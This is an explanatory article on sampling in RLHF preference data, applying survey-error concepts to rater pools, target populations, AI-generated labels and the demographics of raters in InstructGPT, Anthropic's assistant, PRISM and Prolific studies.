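# Who gets sampled when human preference data is collected for model training

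## Preference data as a kind of survey

Human preference data consists of people's judgments about which of an AI model's answers is better. Companies that build chatbots train models on these judgments, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which moves a model towards answers that people would probably prefer. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law article on AI training, collects statements from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that they use or have used RLHF. Papers call the people who compare answers annotators, labelers, crowdworkers or raters. A preference label is one rater's recorded judgment, usually that answer A is better than answer B for a given prompt.

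Developers cannot ask everyone who will use a chatbot which answers they like, so they generalise from a limited number of people. Survey researchers have worked on how to do this since the 1890s, and some now apply their tools to preference data. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) describe RLHF as both survey research, because developers elicit, filter and aggregate human judgments, and content moderation, because the result determines what a model will and will not produce. They find that current practice falls short of established survey standards, including in how developers define the population.

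### From one choice to a trained chatbot

Raters join fairly late in training. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a review for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), developers first train a language model on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it on example answers that people wrote. By then the model can follow instructions. Developers use preference labels to improve it further, because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

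Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on many models' answers. The prompt asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that this was correct as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. The parts of this record that matter for training are the prompt, the two answers and the label.

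Rating screens give raters different choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook by Lambert, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that allows no tie. Developers who used the eight-point scale still reduced each rating to "A" or "B" before training on it. Some developers collect rankings instead. *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice* (Zhao, 2026) reports that about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

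From the labels, developers train a reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the score r, and developers fit the scores so that they predict the raters' choices. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Then exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that a rater prefers A is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%. In training, developers start with the recorded choices and find the scores that make those choices most probable. If 73 out of 100 raters chose A, the best-fitting lead for A is about one point.

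In the last stage, the chatbot writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them in place of the raters, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from moving too far from its fine-tuned starting point. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, adjusts the chatbot directly from the labels, without a separate reward model, but it uses the same Bradley-Terry formula.

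That formula has no term for the rater. Developers who use it assume, as Liu and colleagues point out, that all raters share one preference mechanism. Suppose instead that raters differ, and that A is a blunt answer and B a gentle one. People who like bluntness choose A 90% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 20% of the time. If 60% of the raters like bluntness, A wins 62% of the comparisons and the reward model scores it 0.49 above B. If only 30% of the chatbot's users like bluntness, A would win just 41% of comparisons among users and should score 0.36 below B. Training would then push the chatbot toward blunt answers when most of its users prefer gentle ones, even though every rater answered honestly and the developer fitted the model correctly.

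### Total survey error

Total survey error is the gap between a survey's result and the truth about a population. The framework of the same name sorts this gap by its sources. Groves and Lyberg describe the framework as the central organising structure of survey methodology in their 2010 review, *Total survey error*. Its two branches are representation, which concerns who answers, and measurement, which concerns what their answers mean.

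*balance* (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, 2023), a paper on software for correcting skewed samples, describes the steps in the representation branch. A researcher starts with a target population, the people the survey is meant to describe. The researcher can reach only some of them through a list or channel called the frame, and this mismatch produces coverage error. The researcher then draws a sample from the frame, which introduces sampling error, the chance differences between the sample and the frame. If the people who reply think differently from those who were invited but didn't reply, the result is nonresponse error, a form of selection error. Finally, the researcher may adjust the figures by weighting, which counts some respondents more than others so that group shares match the population.

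The standard cautionary example is the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936. The magazine contacted 10 million Americans drawn from its readership, telephone lists and club membership lists, which underrepresented poorer voters. About 2.4 million replied, and the magazine predicted a decisive victory for Alf Landon. Franklin Roosevelt won with about 62% of the two-party vote. Sarig and colleagues cite research that attributes most of the error to nonresponse rather than to the skewed lists, which are usually blamed. In this account, people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more likely to reply.

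The measurement branch begins with a construct, which is what the researcher wants to know about. The researcher turns it into a question, a respondent answers, and someone processes the answer into data. *The total survey error framework*, a textbook chapter, uses the example of attitudes to online privacy among adults in France. A researcher has to infer what the respondents think from their answers, and then infer what adults in France think from what the respondents think. A bad question or bad sampling can make the result wrong, even if the other is good.

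Errors on either branch can be systematic or random. Imagine running the same survey 1,000 times. Bias is the distance between the average of the 1,000 results and the truth, and variance is the spread of the results around their own average. The two add up to the mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

In the earlier example of the blunt and gentle answers, 41% of users prefer the blunt answer, but 62% of the group that supplies the labels do, so the bias is 21 percentage points. With one label each from 100 raters drawn at random from that group, chance adds a standard deviation of 4.9 points, and the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 21.6 points. With 10,000 raters, chance adds only 0.5 points, and the typical error is 21.0 points. Collecting a hundred times as many labels therefore reduces the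 typical error by only about half a point. Six people drawn at random from the users would do slightly better, with a typical error of 20 points. In survey terms, the 10,000 labels have an effective sample size of between five and six.

Each new label from the same group has a 62% chance of favouring the blunt answer, so with more data the average settles more firmly on 62%, which is the wrong value. The *Literary Digest* had so many replies that chance alone could hardly have moved its result by a tenth of a percentage point.

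### The same errors in preference data

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, argue that a labelling task looks much like a web survey. A person sees a prompt and a set of closed answer choices, and the result is good only if the answers are accurate and the people giving them represent the relevant population. A short course for American pollsters, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, pairs the errors of a survey with those of labelling one by one. Carried through all the stages of a preference dataset, the pairing looks like this:

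| Stage | Problem in a survey | Problem in preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | The researcher defines the wrong group | The developer never states whose preferences the labels stand for |
| Frame (coverage error) | The list misses people or includes outsiders | The rater pool, meaning everyone who could get the task, misses people or includes outsiders |
| Sample (sampling error) | Chance decides who gets an invitation | Chance decides which raters, prompts and answers come up |
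| Respondents (selection error) | People who reply differ from people who do not | Raters who take the task judge differently from the rest of the pool |
| Adjustment | The weights leave out a characteristic that matters | The developer usually applies no weights |
| Construct (validity) | The question misses the concept | "Better" means something else to the rater than to the developer |
| Response (measurement error) | The respondent misreads, guesses or hurries | The rater misreads, guesses or hurries |
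| Processing | Someone miscodes the answers | The developer drops ties or filters out disagreement |

Many developers now use AI models to make some of the comparisons, and Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest chatbots is unknown. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines the resulting bias as any difference between the model's probability of choosing an answer and the human probability. In survey terms, including the model is a coverage error, because it is on the list of respondents but outside the population being surveyed.

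Eckman and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that bias arises when people's readiness to take part correlates with the answers they would give, so an unusual group of raters does not always produce biased labels. A survey about health insurance that recruits in doctors' waiting rooms will overstate coverage, because insured people are more likely to be there. Recruiting in the same place might not bias a survey about favourite colours. By this reasoning, the choice of raters matters little for reading handwritten digits but a good deal for judging which of two answers is more helpful. At the time, applying this to preference labels was mainly an inference, because their evidence came from tasks such as spotting personal attacks or offensive language.

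A complete set of numbers for the table is also unlikely. Estimating every error component is expensive, so most surveys never do it. Groves and Little (2011), in *2011 Hansen Lecture*, call the measurement of many components burdensome and lagging. The framework has been most useful at the design stage, when researchers are deciding where to spend money.

### Three samples in one dataset

A pollster writes a short list of questions and samples people to answer them, while the maker of a preference dataset samples the questions too. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* represents each record as a prompt, two answers from a generating model, and a label. The prompt comes from a prompt distribution, which is the mix of topics, tasks and languages in the dataset. The two answers are sampled from everything the model could have written. The label comes from a rater,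 whom the paper's notation does not include. Raters, prompts and answers are therefore three separate samples, and each can miss part of the population it should cover.

Preference data samples answers as well as people, which is easy to overlook. A label records that one answer was preferred to the other on the screen, and Lambert stresses that both may be wrong. Developers also try to collect labels on answers from the model they are training, or a closely related one, because models write differently. Labels on another model's answers may be of little use for the choices the new chatbot will face.

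The three samples can come from different places. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented language model, took its prompts for this stage from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, but did not train on the dataset's answers or labels. All the scores came from an existing open reward model, so the preferences that shaped the finished chatbot were those in the reward model's training data, not those of the HH-RLHF raters. The prompts still had an effect, since training on the unfiltered set made the chatbot noticeably worse at other tasks, especially coding.

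Three samples also mean three sources of chance error, and the total number of labels controls only part of it. If each sample is random and everyone labels equally much, the variance of an average over the dataset is roughly

V(raters)/number of raters + V(prompts)/number of prompts + V(answers)/number of answer pairs + V(rest)/number of labels

where each V stands for how much judgments vary from that source. Suppose raters differ in their taste for long answers, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A team of 40 raters then leaves a chance error of 1.6 points from this source alone, whether each of them supplies 100 labels or 10,000. Only more raters would reduce it.

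*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) breaks down the variance in scores that three judges gave to 141 items from a safety test. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, disagreements between judges over particular items for another 16.7%, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Adding judges would therefore have improved precision more than adding test items. The shares may differ for preference labels, but a developer could run the same calculation on any dataset that records which rater gave each label.

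### Where the comparison fails

A survey estimates a figure, such as the share of adults without health insurance, while preference labels train a function that has to score answers to prompts no rater ever saw. Eckman and colleagues conclude in the 2024 paper that the labels on any single item need not reflect the population's views, as long as the labels across the items do.

Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, gives this a mathematical form. Qiu treats a preference dataset as a sample of pairs, each consisting of a person and an issue, and asks how many pairs it takes before agreement with the sample is a reliable guide to agreement with the population. For two-way choices the answer is that the gap stays below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every candidate function at once, if the number of pairs is at least

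(c/ε²) · VC · (log VC + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

Here c is a constant and VC, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the family of candidate functions is. The sample a pollster needs to estimate one percentage depends on the precision required, while a developer needs more data for a more flexible model, which can fit the quirks of a small sample. Qiu's guarantee also assumes that the people are drawn at random from the population and the issues at random from those that matter. If the pool of people is skewed, more pairs bring the function closer to the pool's preferences rather than the population's.

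In a typical survey everyone answers the same few questions, while in labelling about three people judge each of many thousands of items, according to the Eckman and colleagues short course. In *Bringing Survey Methodology to Machine Learning*, Eckman, Kern and colleagues report an experiment on offensive language in which about 900 raters judged 50 tweets each. Each of the 3,000 tweets received three labels under each of five versions of the task, for a total of 45,000. If all 900 people had answered the same 50 questions, the total would have been the same, but each question would have had 900 answers and a standard error of at most 1.7 percentage points. With three labels the standard error can reach 29 points, so no group of three people can represent a population on any one item, whoever they are.

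Survey respondents usually fill in one questionnaire and are counted once, but raters often keep labeling until they choose to stop, so those who label the most have the most influence on the dataset. If 40 people supply 100,000 labels, each supplies 2,500 on average, and a single rater's habits can affect a noticeable part of the dataset.

The correct answer is also less clear in preference data than in a survey. A survey question, such as how many hours of television someone watched yesterday, has a true answer for each respondent. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* that in most labelling the true answer belongs to the item. A claim is true or false whoever reads it, so a rater who differs has made an error. Preferences fit the survey model better, since two raters can disagree and both be right about what they prefer. But an ordinary reward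 model gives each answer one score, as if the truth belonged to the item. Chew and colleagues extend their model to cases where each rater has their own true answer, and offer a test of which version suits a given task. Raters may also have no settled preference, which is a further measurement problem.

D'Alonzo and colleagues point out that developers instruct raters on how to interpret good behaviour before they begin. This is ordinary quality control for a developer, but it would ruin a political poll. A preference label therefore reflects the company's guidelines as well as the rater's own opinion.

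These differences help explain why the word "representative" causes confusion. It was never precise in statistics either. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace it to the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer, who in the 1890s wanted a sample to be an "approximate miniature" of the population. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman applied the word to the sampling method instead. In the theory that grew out of Neyman's work, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. A sample can then include a disproportionate number of people from a small group, because the researcher can use those known chances to correct the imbalance by weighting.

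Eckman and colleagues explain in their short course that ideal machine learning data represents each category equally and includes rare cases more often than they occur. Developers judge success by how well the model performs on new cases. Some go further and select the comparisons that will improve the reward model most. Liu and colleagues show that, under the Bradley-Terry formula, a comparison with a nearly certain outcome adds almost no information. This selection therefore favours comparisons with less certain outcomes, and by design the resulting prompts poorly represent what users ask.

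The short course describes surveys as sampling rare groups in proportion, which overstates the contrast with machine learning, since pollsters also oversample small groups. Pollsters then weight the responses, a step that machine-learning researchers typically leave out. For specialised tasks, the course puts expertise ahead of representativeness, so a developer who wants labels on medical answers may do better with doctors than with a cross-section of the public. For other tasks, a representative method in Neyman's sense requires a named population from which to draw the raters. The 2024 paper by Eckman and colleagues leaves open whether that population should be the people who use a model or the people it affects.

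## Whose preferences the data should represent

A sample of raters can be biased only relative to a target population, the people whose preferences the data should represent. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) list several candidates: the organisation that trains the model, the customers who build products on it, the end users of those products, and the wider population that the model may affect. They say they have shown only that a model can follow one particular group's preferences in one application, and they do not claim that their raters, researchers or customers are the right group.

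### One prompt, five target populations

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early Anthropic paper, Bai, Jones and colleagues asked their trained model whether two men should be allowed to marry. The model replied that it had no personal opinions, then said that every US state allows same-sex marriage and that 60% of Americans support it. Bai and colleagues thought the focus on America probably came from training in English by US-based crowdworkers.

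Suppose US-based raters compare this American answer with one that describes how law and opinion vary between countries, and 72% of them prefer the American answer. Suppose also that 70% of all Americans would prefer it, but only 20% of people elsewhere. With these invented figures, the same labels can be nearly perfect or badly wrong:

| Target population | Share preferring the American answer | Bias of the labels |
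|---|---|---|
| The US public | 70% | 2 points |
| Current users, if half are American | 45% | 27 points |
| Everyone affected, if a tenth are American | 25% | 47 points |
| Experts in comparative family law | 15% | 57 points |
| The developer, if it favours the international answer | 0% | 72 points |

If the developer favoured the American answer instead, the raters' majority choice would be right and the other 28% of labels would be mistakes.

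Each target also has practical problems. The developer's preferences are the easiest to check against, because researchers can label some comparisons themselves. Bai and colleagues did this and agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. That is a poor result if the crowdworkers were meant to reproduce the researchers' judgments, but it gives little evidence of how well they matched anyone else's.

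Who counts as a "current user" depends on who already has access. For most of the InstructGPT project, OpenAI admitted users from a waitlist that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this biased the group towards OpenAI's own networks. They also point out that customers and end users can want different things. For example, a company may want a chatbot that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want.

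A country's public is easier to sample because census figures show what the sample's makeup should be, but a developer with users around the world needs a reason to pick one country. The most inclusive target is everyone affected by the model, but nobody has a list of those people. Experts can describe each country's marriage law, but their expertise doesn't settle what the law should be.

### Coyne's three roles for raters

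Whose preferences the data should represent depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles: extension, evidence and authority.

In the extension role, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case. They should answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule labels they disagree with. In the evidence role, labels give the designers new information, which they would be irrational to ignore. A label may be evidence about a fact, such as whether a claim is true, or about a community's views, such as whether people find a joke offensive.

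In the authority role, the raters decide. Designers have a reason to follow the labels because of who the raters are, even when the designers think the raters are wrong. A lone crowdworker does not have this authority. Coyne compares a group that does to a "mini-legislature" and thinks its members must be chosen randomly or representatively and the developer must agree to be bound by their decisions.

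One objection is that raters cannot have authority over a company that hires them and writes their questions. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then submit to their supervision. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an agency is usually backed by law, whereas a company that has only promised to follow its raters can go back on that promise.

The roles call for different ways of collecting labels:

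| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check labels | How to combine votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare with the designers' labels or with other raters | Take the majority verdict and treat dissent as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Compare raters with each other | Usually take the majority verdict |
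| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views well | Would most people find this offensive? | Do not use agreement, since disagreement is part of the finding | Keep the share of votes on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Do not use agreement with designers or other raters | Use a rule that is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

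The case for settling factual questions by majority vote comes from Condorcet's jury theorem. If each rater is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 11 raters is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is wrong 98% of the time. So on a question that most people get wrong, adding more members of the public makes the majority less likely to be right, and the developer needs raters who know the subject.

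Data meant to represent a community's views needs to record what share of people prefer each answer. If 60% prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a score about 0.4 points higher. If the developer records only the majority's choice, the data looks as if everyone preferred A, and training widens the gap as far as the settings allow.

Coyne argues that the roles of extension and authority contradict each other, because choosing raters who agree with the designers removes the independence that authority requires. Extension and evidence also usually conflict, unless the designers themselves want to follow the facts or the community. Evidence and authority can be compatible. For example, people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are randomly selected citizens.

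### InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the labelling instructions, answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and favoured applicants who agreed with the researchers' own labels. They also had raters put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A rater could therefore prefer opposite answers to the same prompt at the two stages without having changed their mind.

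The classification fits these working methods better than it fits the team's stated aims. Coyne quotes a passage in which Ouyang and colleagues say they are aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. In the same discussion, they say they are aligning it to the raters' preferences and, because the prompts came from customers, implicitly to what customers value. They describe several influences on the data and don't pick one as the target.

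Coyne places Anthropic's assistant in the category "evidence". Bai and colleagues wrote that they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would work as well as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. They selected raters for the quality and variety of their conversations with the model, on the theory that people who wrote well would also judge well.

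Whether it was sound to choose good writers as labelers depends on what their labels were evidence of, which Coyne doesn't settle. The choice is reasonable if some answers are in fact more helpful than others and good writers are better at recognizing them. If the labels were evidence about what the public wants, choosing good writers introduces bias.

Bai and colleagues were mainly testing a training method, and any consistent set of preferences might have been enough for that. They say they avoided the question of how a deployed model should behave, and that researchers alone should not answer it. They suggest that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could create preference data and involve a wider range of people in its decisions.

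### When a project mixes the roles

Coyne makes three charges against projects that mix roles without noticing. One is self-defeat, where one part of a project undermines another, as when a developer wants to learn a community's standards but removes raters who disagree with the designers. Coyne finds minor cases in both 2022 projects. Anthropic's researchers discussed hard cases with raters over Slack, and so mixed their own judgments into the evidence. OpenAI's researchers asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they could identify sensitive speech for, which suggests that raters had the role of evidence rather than extension.

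The charge against OpenAI seems weak. Ouyang and colleagues explain that they wanted raters who could recognise sensitive content in many areas, and that they could not legally hire by demographic group. If the researchers wanted the model to respond to what different groups find offensive, raters who could recognise such content were helping carry out the researchers' wishes. Coyne's own exception for designers who want to follow a community seems to cover this case.

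Fragmentation happens when instructions leave raters to guess their role. When raters are asked which reply to the marriage question is more helpful, one may pick the reply the company would want, another the reply most people would like, and another their own favourite. The dataset then mixes answers to three different questions. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why raters often disagree, but does not test the idea.

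Coyne's example is the InstructGPT instruction to check that answers are helpful, truthful and harmless. The full instructions are less vague than this quotation suggests. They define each criterion at some length, with examples, and explain how to trade one off against another, although they end by telling raters to use their best judgment.

Misattribution means describing the raters' role in a project inaccurately. Coyne considers it the most troubling of the charges, because a company could claim to have deferred to the public or to experts while keeping control, and so appear less responsible for harm. Anthropic's detailed instructions to its raters support this charge better than the Slack channel does. Anthropic told raters that the assistant should always be polite and friendly, never condone obviously illegal behaviour, and help as a friend or subject expert would. Raters who followed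 these instructions were not interpreting helpfulness entirely as they saw fit. However, Bai and colleagues published excerpts from the instructions, so a careful reader can see how much guidance the raters received.

### Whether raters ought to be representative

The usual case for representative raters has four premises:

1. Raters' labels affect how the chatbot behaves.
2. People who become raters judge differently from the rest of the population.
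3. The population's judgments, rather than the developer's, should decide how the chatbot behaves.
4. A pool that mirrors the population is the best way to bring those judgments in.

Few people dispute that labels have some effect, although the underlying model and the training method matter too. Eckman and colleagues argue that whether raters judge differently depends on the task. For example, a cyclist who resents cars parked in bike lanes is more likely to accept a job labelling photos of parking violations, and to see a violation where others see none.

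The claim that the population should decide is the most disputed. Coyne says that if raters are there to extend the designers' judgments, complaints about representation are "simply misplaced". One would then expect the raters to resemble the designers. Companies also have some claim to choose how their products talk, since their reputations depend on it, and leaving the decision to them makes clear who is responsible for harm. But Coyne also warns that using raters this way lets an arbitrary few decide and risks elitism and paternalism.

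The extension reply therefore answers only one version of the complaint, by showing that the raters may represent the developer's preferences well. A critic can still object that the developer should not have chosen its own preferences as the target, particularly when the chatbot's answers affect people who had no say.

Even if the public's judgments should count, a pool that mirrors the public is not always the best way to learn them. A few people who are unusually good at predicting what a community thinks could be enough, although Coyne regards a proportional sample as the default. For learning facts about harm, including people with many relevant differences (diversity) matters more than including them in roughly the same proportions as the population (representativeness).

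Suppose a certain kind of answer harms a group that makes up 2% of the population, in ways outsiders rarely notice. A random sample of 40 raters has a 45% chance of including nobody from that group. A developer who wants to find out about the harm might include five members among the 40, about six times the group's share of the population. To estimate what the population thinks, the developer would then have to weight their labels down to 2% of the total.

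Proportional votes can also give the wrong result when an answer mainly concerns a minority. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to raters from a group when a text disproportionately affects that group. Someone who wants raters to hold authority could accept this as fair, but it departs from one person, one vote and needs a separate justification.

So the argument is strong for some questions and weak for others, and Coyne recommends collecting labels separately for each. Designers can set the chatbot's tone. People with relevant knowledge should judge whether a medication dose is correct, and community opinion should determine whether repeating offensive song lyrics is acceptable. A representative group should decide whether the chatbot takes a stance on who won the 2020 US election. Although that question has a factual answer, Coyne thinks a policy of refusing to give it raises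 questions of democratic legitimacy.

The marriage prompt contains several of these questions. Lawyers can check the legal claims and the developer can choose the tone, but a representative group should decide whether the chatbot takes a side. Somebody has to sort the questions and weigh the results, and that person has considerable power. For example, a developer that treats taking sides as a matter of tone keeps that decision for itself. Coyne leaves the weighing unresolved and suggests that the same three roles apply to it.

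### When an AI model supplies the labels

When an AI model compares answers in place of human raters, the preference data reflects the judgments of the people who wrote the model's instructions and the people whose writing and labels it was trained on.

Sometimes the instructions name a target population. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reproduces two such prompts. One casts the judge as an expert rater of harmful responses and lists what to look for, including discrimination and help with illegal acts. The other has the judge predict which of two answers to a Reddit question readers would be more likely to upvote. In Coyne's terms, a developer using the harm prompt seeks expert evidence, while one using the Reddit prompt seeks evidence about a community. A developer can change the target population by editing a sentence, but has to compare the judge's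 choices with real people's choices to find out whether they represent the new population.

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic researchers replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's judgments based on written principles. They started with models already trained on crowdworkers' helpfulness labels, so those crowdworkers still had some influence. Coyne sees the choice of principles as extension, because the designers write them. When the model applies a word like "harmful", it draws on the text it learned from, whose writers were not sampled to represent a population. That text may reflect moral reasoning, community standards or both.

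A current example is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026. It describes itself as a statement of Anthropic's intentions and the final authority on the company's vision for Claude. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Those rankings serve as preference labels.

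Anthropic staff, several Claude models and many other contributors wrote Anthropic's constitution. Anthropic also asked outside experts for feedback. In a personal blog post, Willison (2026) counted fifteen outside reviewers in the acknowledgements, two of them Catholic clergy. Their feedback is useful evidence because they may well catch errors and raise neglected concerns. But they are not a sample of the public, and Anthropic keeps the final say, so the constitution is mainly an example of extension. The charge of misattribution is weak here because Anthropic openly presents the constitution as its own intentions.

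The document also sets out whose wishes count once Claude is in use. Askell and colleagues say Claude should give weight to instructions from some people, such as the businesses that build on it and their users. It should consider the interests of third parties affected by its answers, but not take instructions from them.

Much still depends on how Claude interprets the text. Askell and colleagues say that by "good values" they don't mean a fixed set of correct ones, and they generally prefer judgment to strict rules. Joe Carlsmith, one of the lead authors, defended this approach in a personal capacity in a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026, arguing that models understand moral common sense and "have the same intuitive judgment that we do". That judgment may be a good guide where nearly everyone agrees. But people's intuitions differ on the marriage question, so a model's ranking of the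 two answers will favour some people's views over others'.

Carlsmith also suggested that documents of this kind could one day go through official democratic processes. A developer that wanted the public's authority would then need a representative group to write or approve the principles, even if no member of the public compared two answers.

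## Who can be in the rater pool

Once a developer has chosen a target population, it usually finds raters through a company that supplies them or a website where people sign up for paid online tasks. The rater pool is everyone who could get the task this way. Coverage error arises when that pool doesn't match the target population.

### The size of coverage error

The bias from leaving people out depends on how many are missing and how differently they would judge:

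coverage bias = share left out × (mean of those covered − mean of those left out)

Suppose a pool leaves out 40% of a chatbot's users, and 60% of the users in the pool prefer answer A to answer B, compared with 45% of those left out. The pool then overstates the preference for A by 0.40 × (60 − 45), or 6 percentage points, because the true figure for all users is 54%. A reward model trained on the pool's labels would score A 0.41 above B, instead of the correct 0.16.

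The developer can't detect this from its labels, which show only the 60% support for A among raters. If it knows nothing about the missing users, their support could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so support among all users could be between 36% and 76%. A small survey of the missing users would narrow that range.

In practice, rater pools leave out almost everyone. A platform with 200,000 American members would cover less than 0.1% of American adults. Because coverage is so low, the bias nearly equals the full difference between how members and non-members judge. Doubling the membership would barely reduce it if the new members resembled the old ones. On some tasks, though, members and non-members judge much alike, so the bias is small.

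### The pools of 2020 to 2022

OpenAI's early rater pools were small and international. Of the 21 raters for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) who answered a voluntary survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Ouyang and colleagues report that of the 19 who answered a similar survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or over, and nearly 90% had a university degree. Most respondents were not American, but at least 96% of the project's prompts were in English.

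These nationality percentages are consistent with 18 answers, so 22% would be four people and 17% would be three. If all 40 contractors received the survey, the share of Filipinos among them could be anywhere from 10% to 65%, depending on the nationalities of those who didn't answer.

The ethnicity answers are even harder to interpret. Ten of the 19 respondents identified as Southeast Asian, but only four gave a Southeast Asian nationality. The published list of ethnicities has no South Asian category, so the Bangladeshi respondents probably chose Southeast Asian instead. In *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of what AI companies publish about their training, Chalkidis (2025) takes the answers to mean that 53% of the raters were based in Southeast Asia. But the published tables list ethnicity and nationality, not where the respondents lived.

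Anthropic recruited only in the United States. Bai and colleagues invited experienced workers from Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and later added freelancers from Upwork. They had also tried workers from other countries but found their data considerably worse. They based this on spot checks and say they did not study it systematically. That is thin evidence for excluding most of the world, especially since their spot checks of US workers looked mainly at how well people wrote. According to Chalkidis, 68% of the resulting raters were White, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a degree.

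*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes a related Anthropic project in which 324 US crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot. Only 115 filled in the demographic survey. Of those, 79% were White, compared with 75.8% of the US population, and the share of college graduates was well above the national figure.

The two companies' pools left out different countries, but both had few older people and few people without a degree. If people in these groups prefer shorter or plainer answers, for instance, neither dataset would have shown it clearly.

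### PRISM and the limits of Prolific

To recruit more widely for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues used Prolific, a platform where people take part in research studies for pay, to find 1,500 English speakers in late 2023. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. They earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average.

For the UK and the US, Kirk and colleagues used samples matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Prolific offered such samples only for those two countries and required at least 300 people in each. Most Prolific members elsewhere lived in Europe or North America, so a single study open to all other countries would have filled up with people from those regions. Kirk and colleagues instead ran 33 separate studies, each for a country with more than one eligible member, and set quotas to give each world region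 a similar number of participants.

Quotas can only select from the people on a platform. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their sample still skews White, Western and educated. The English requirement also excludes most people in many of the countries they recruited from. The figure of 75 countries slightly overstates the pool's reach, because it counts where people were born. Someone born in Lagos who lives in London adds Nigeria to the list but may not judge answers as people in Nigeria would. The 38 countries of residence are a better guide.

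Even a census-matched sample from Prolific can differ a good deal from the public. In their short course for pollsters, Eckman and colleagues, one of whom works at Prolific, say the platform offers "representative annotator pools". For *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) surveyed Americans about AI in late 2024, recruiting 1,510 through Prolific's "Representative Sample" option and 1,099 through Ipsos and other survey panels. The Ipsos sample matched the census on more characteristics, including education and income.

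The Prolific and Ipsos samples gave significantly different answers to 82% of the questions. For example, 57% of the Prolific sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the Ipsos sample. The Prolific participants were also more educated, more liberal and much more familiar with AI. Among them, 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample.

These differences explain very little of the gap in opinion. Pauketat and colleagues compared the samples on six scales, such as moral concern for AI, and estimated how much of each gap came from age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI. These characteristics accounted for less than 8% of the gap on two scales and predicted a gap in the opposite direction on the other four. People on Prolific differ from people on the other panels in some way that the researchers did not measure, so a developer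 can't remove the gap just by setting quotas for age, sex and ethnicity.

The Ipsos sample also came from online panels, so 66% may not be the true value. The gap may also be larger because the questions were about AI, which the platform's members use so much. It could be smaller if people were choosing between two recipes. Some pools of volunteers are also better than others. In a 2016 Pew Research Center comparison reproduced in the short course, the best online opt-in sample missed 20 benchmark figures by 5.8 points on average, while Pew's own panel, recruited by random sampling, missed them by 7.8.

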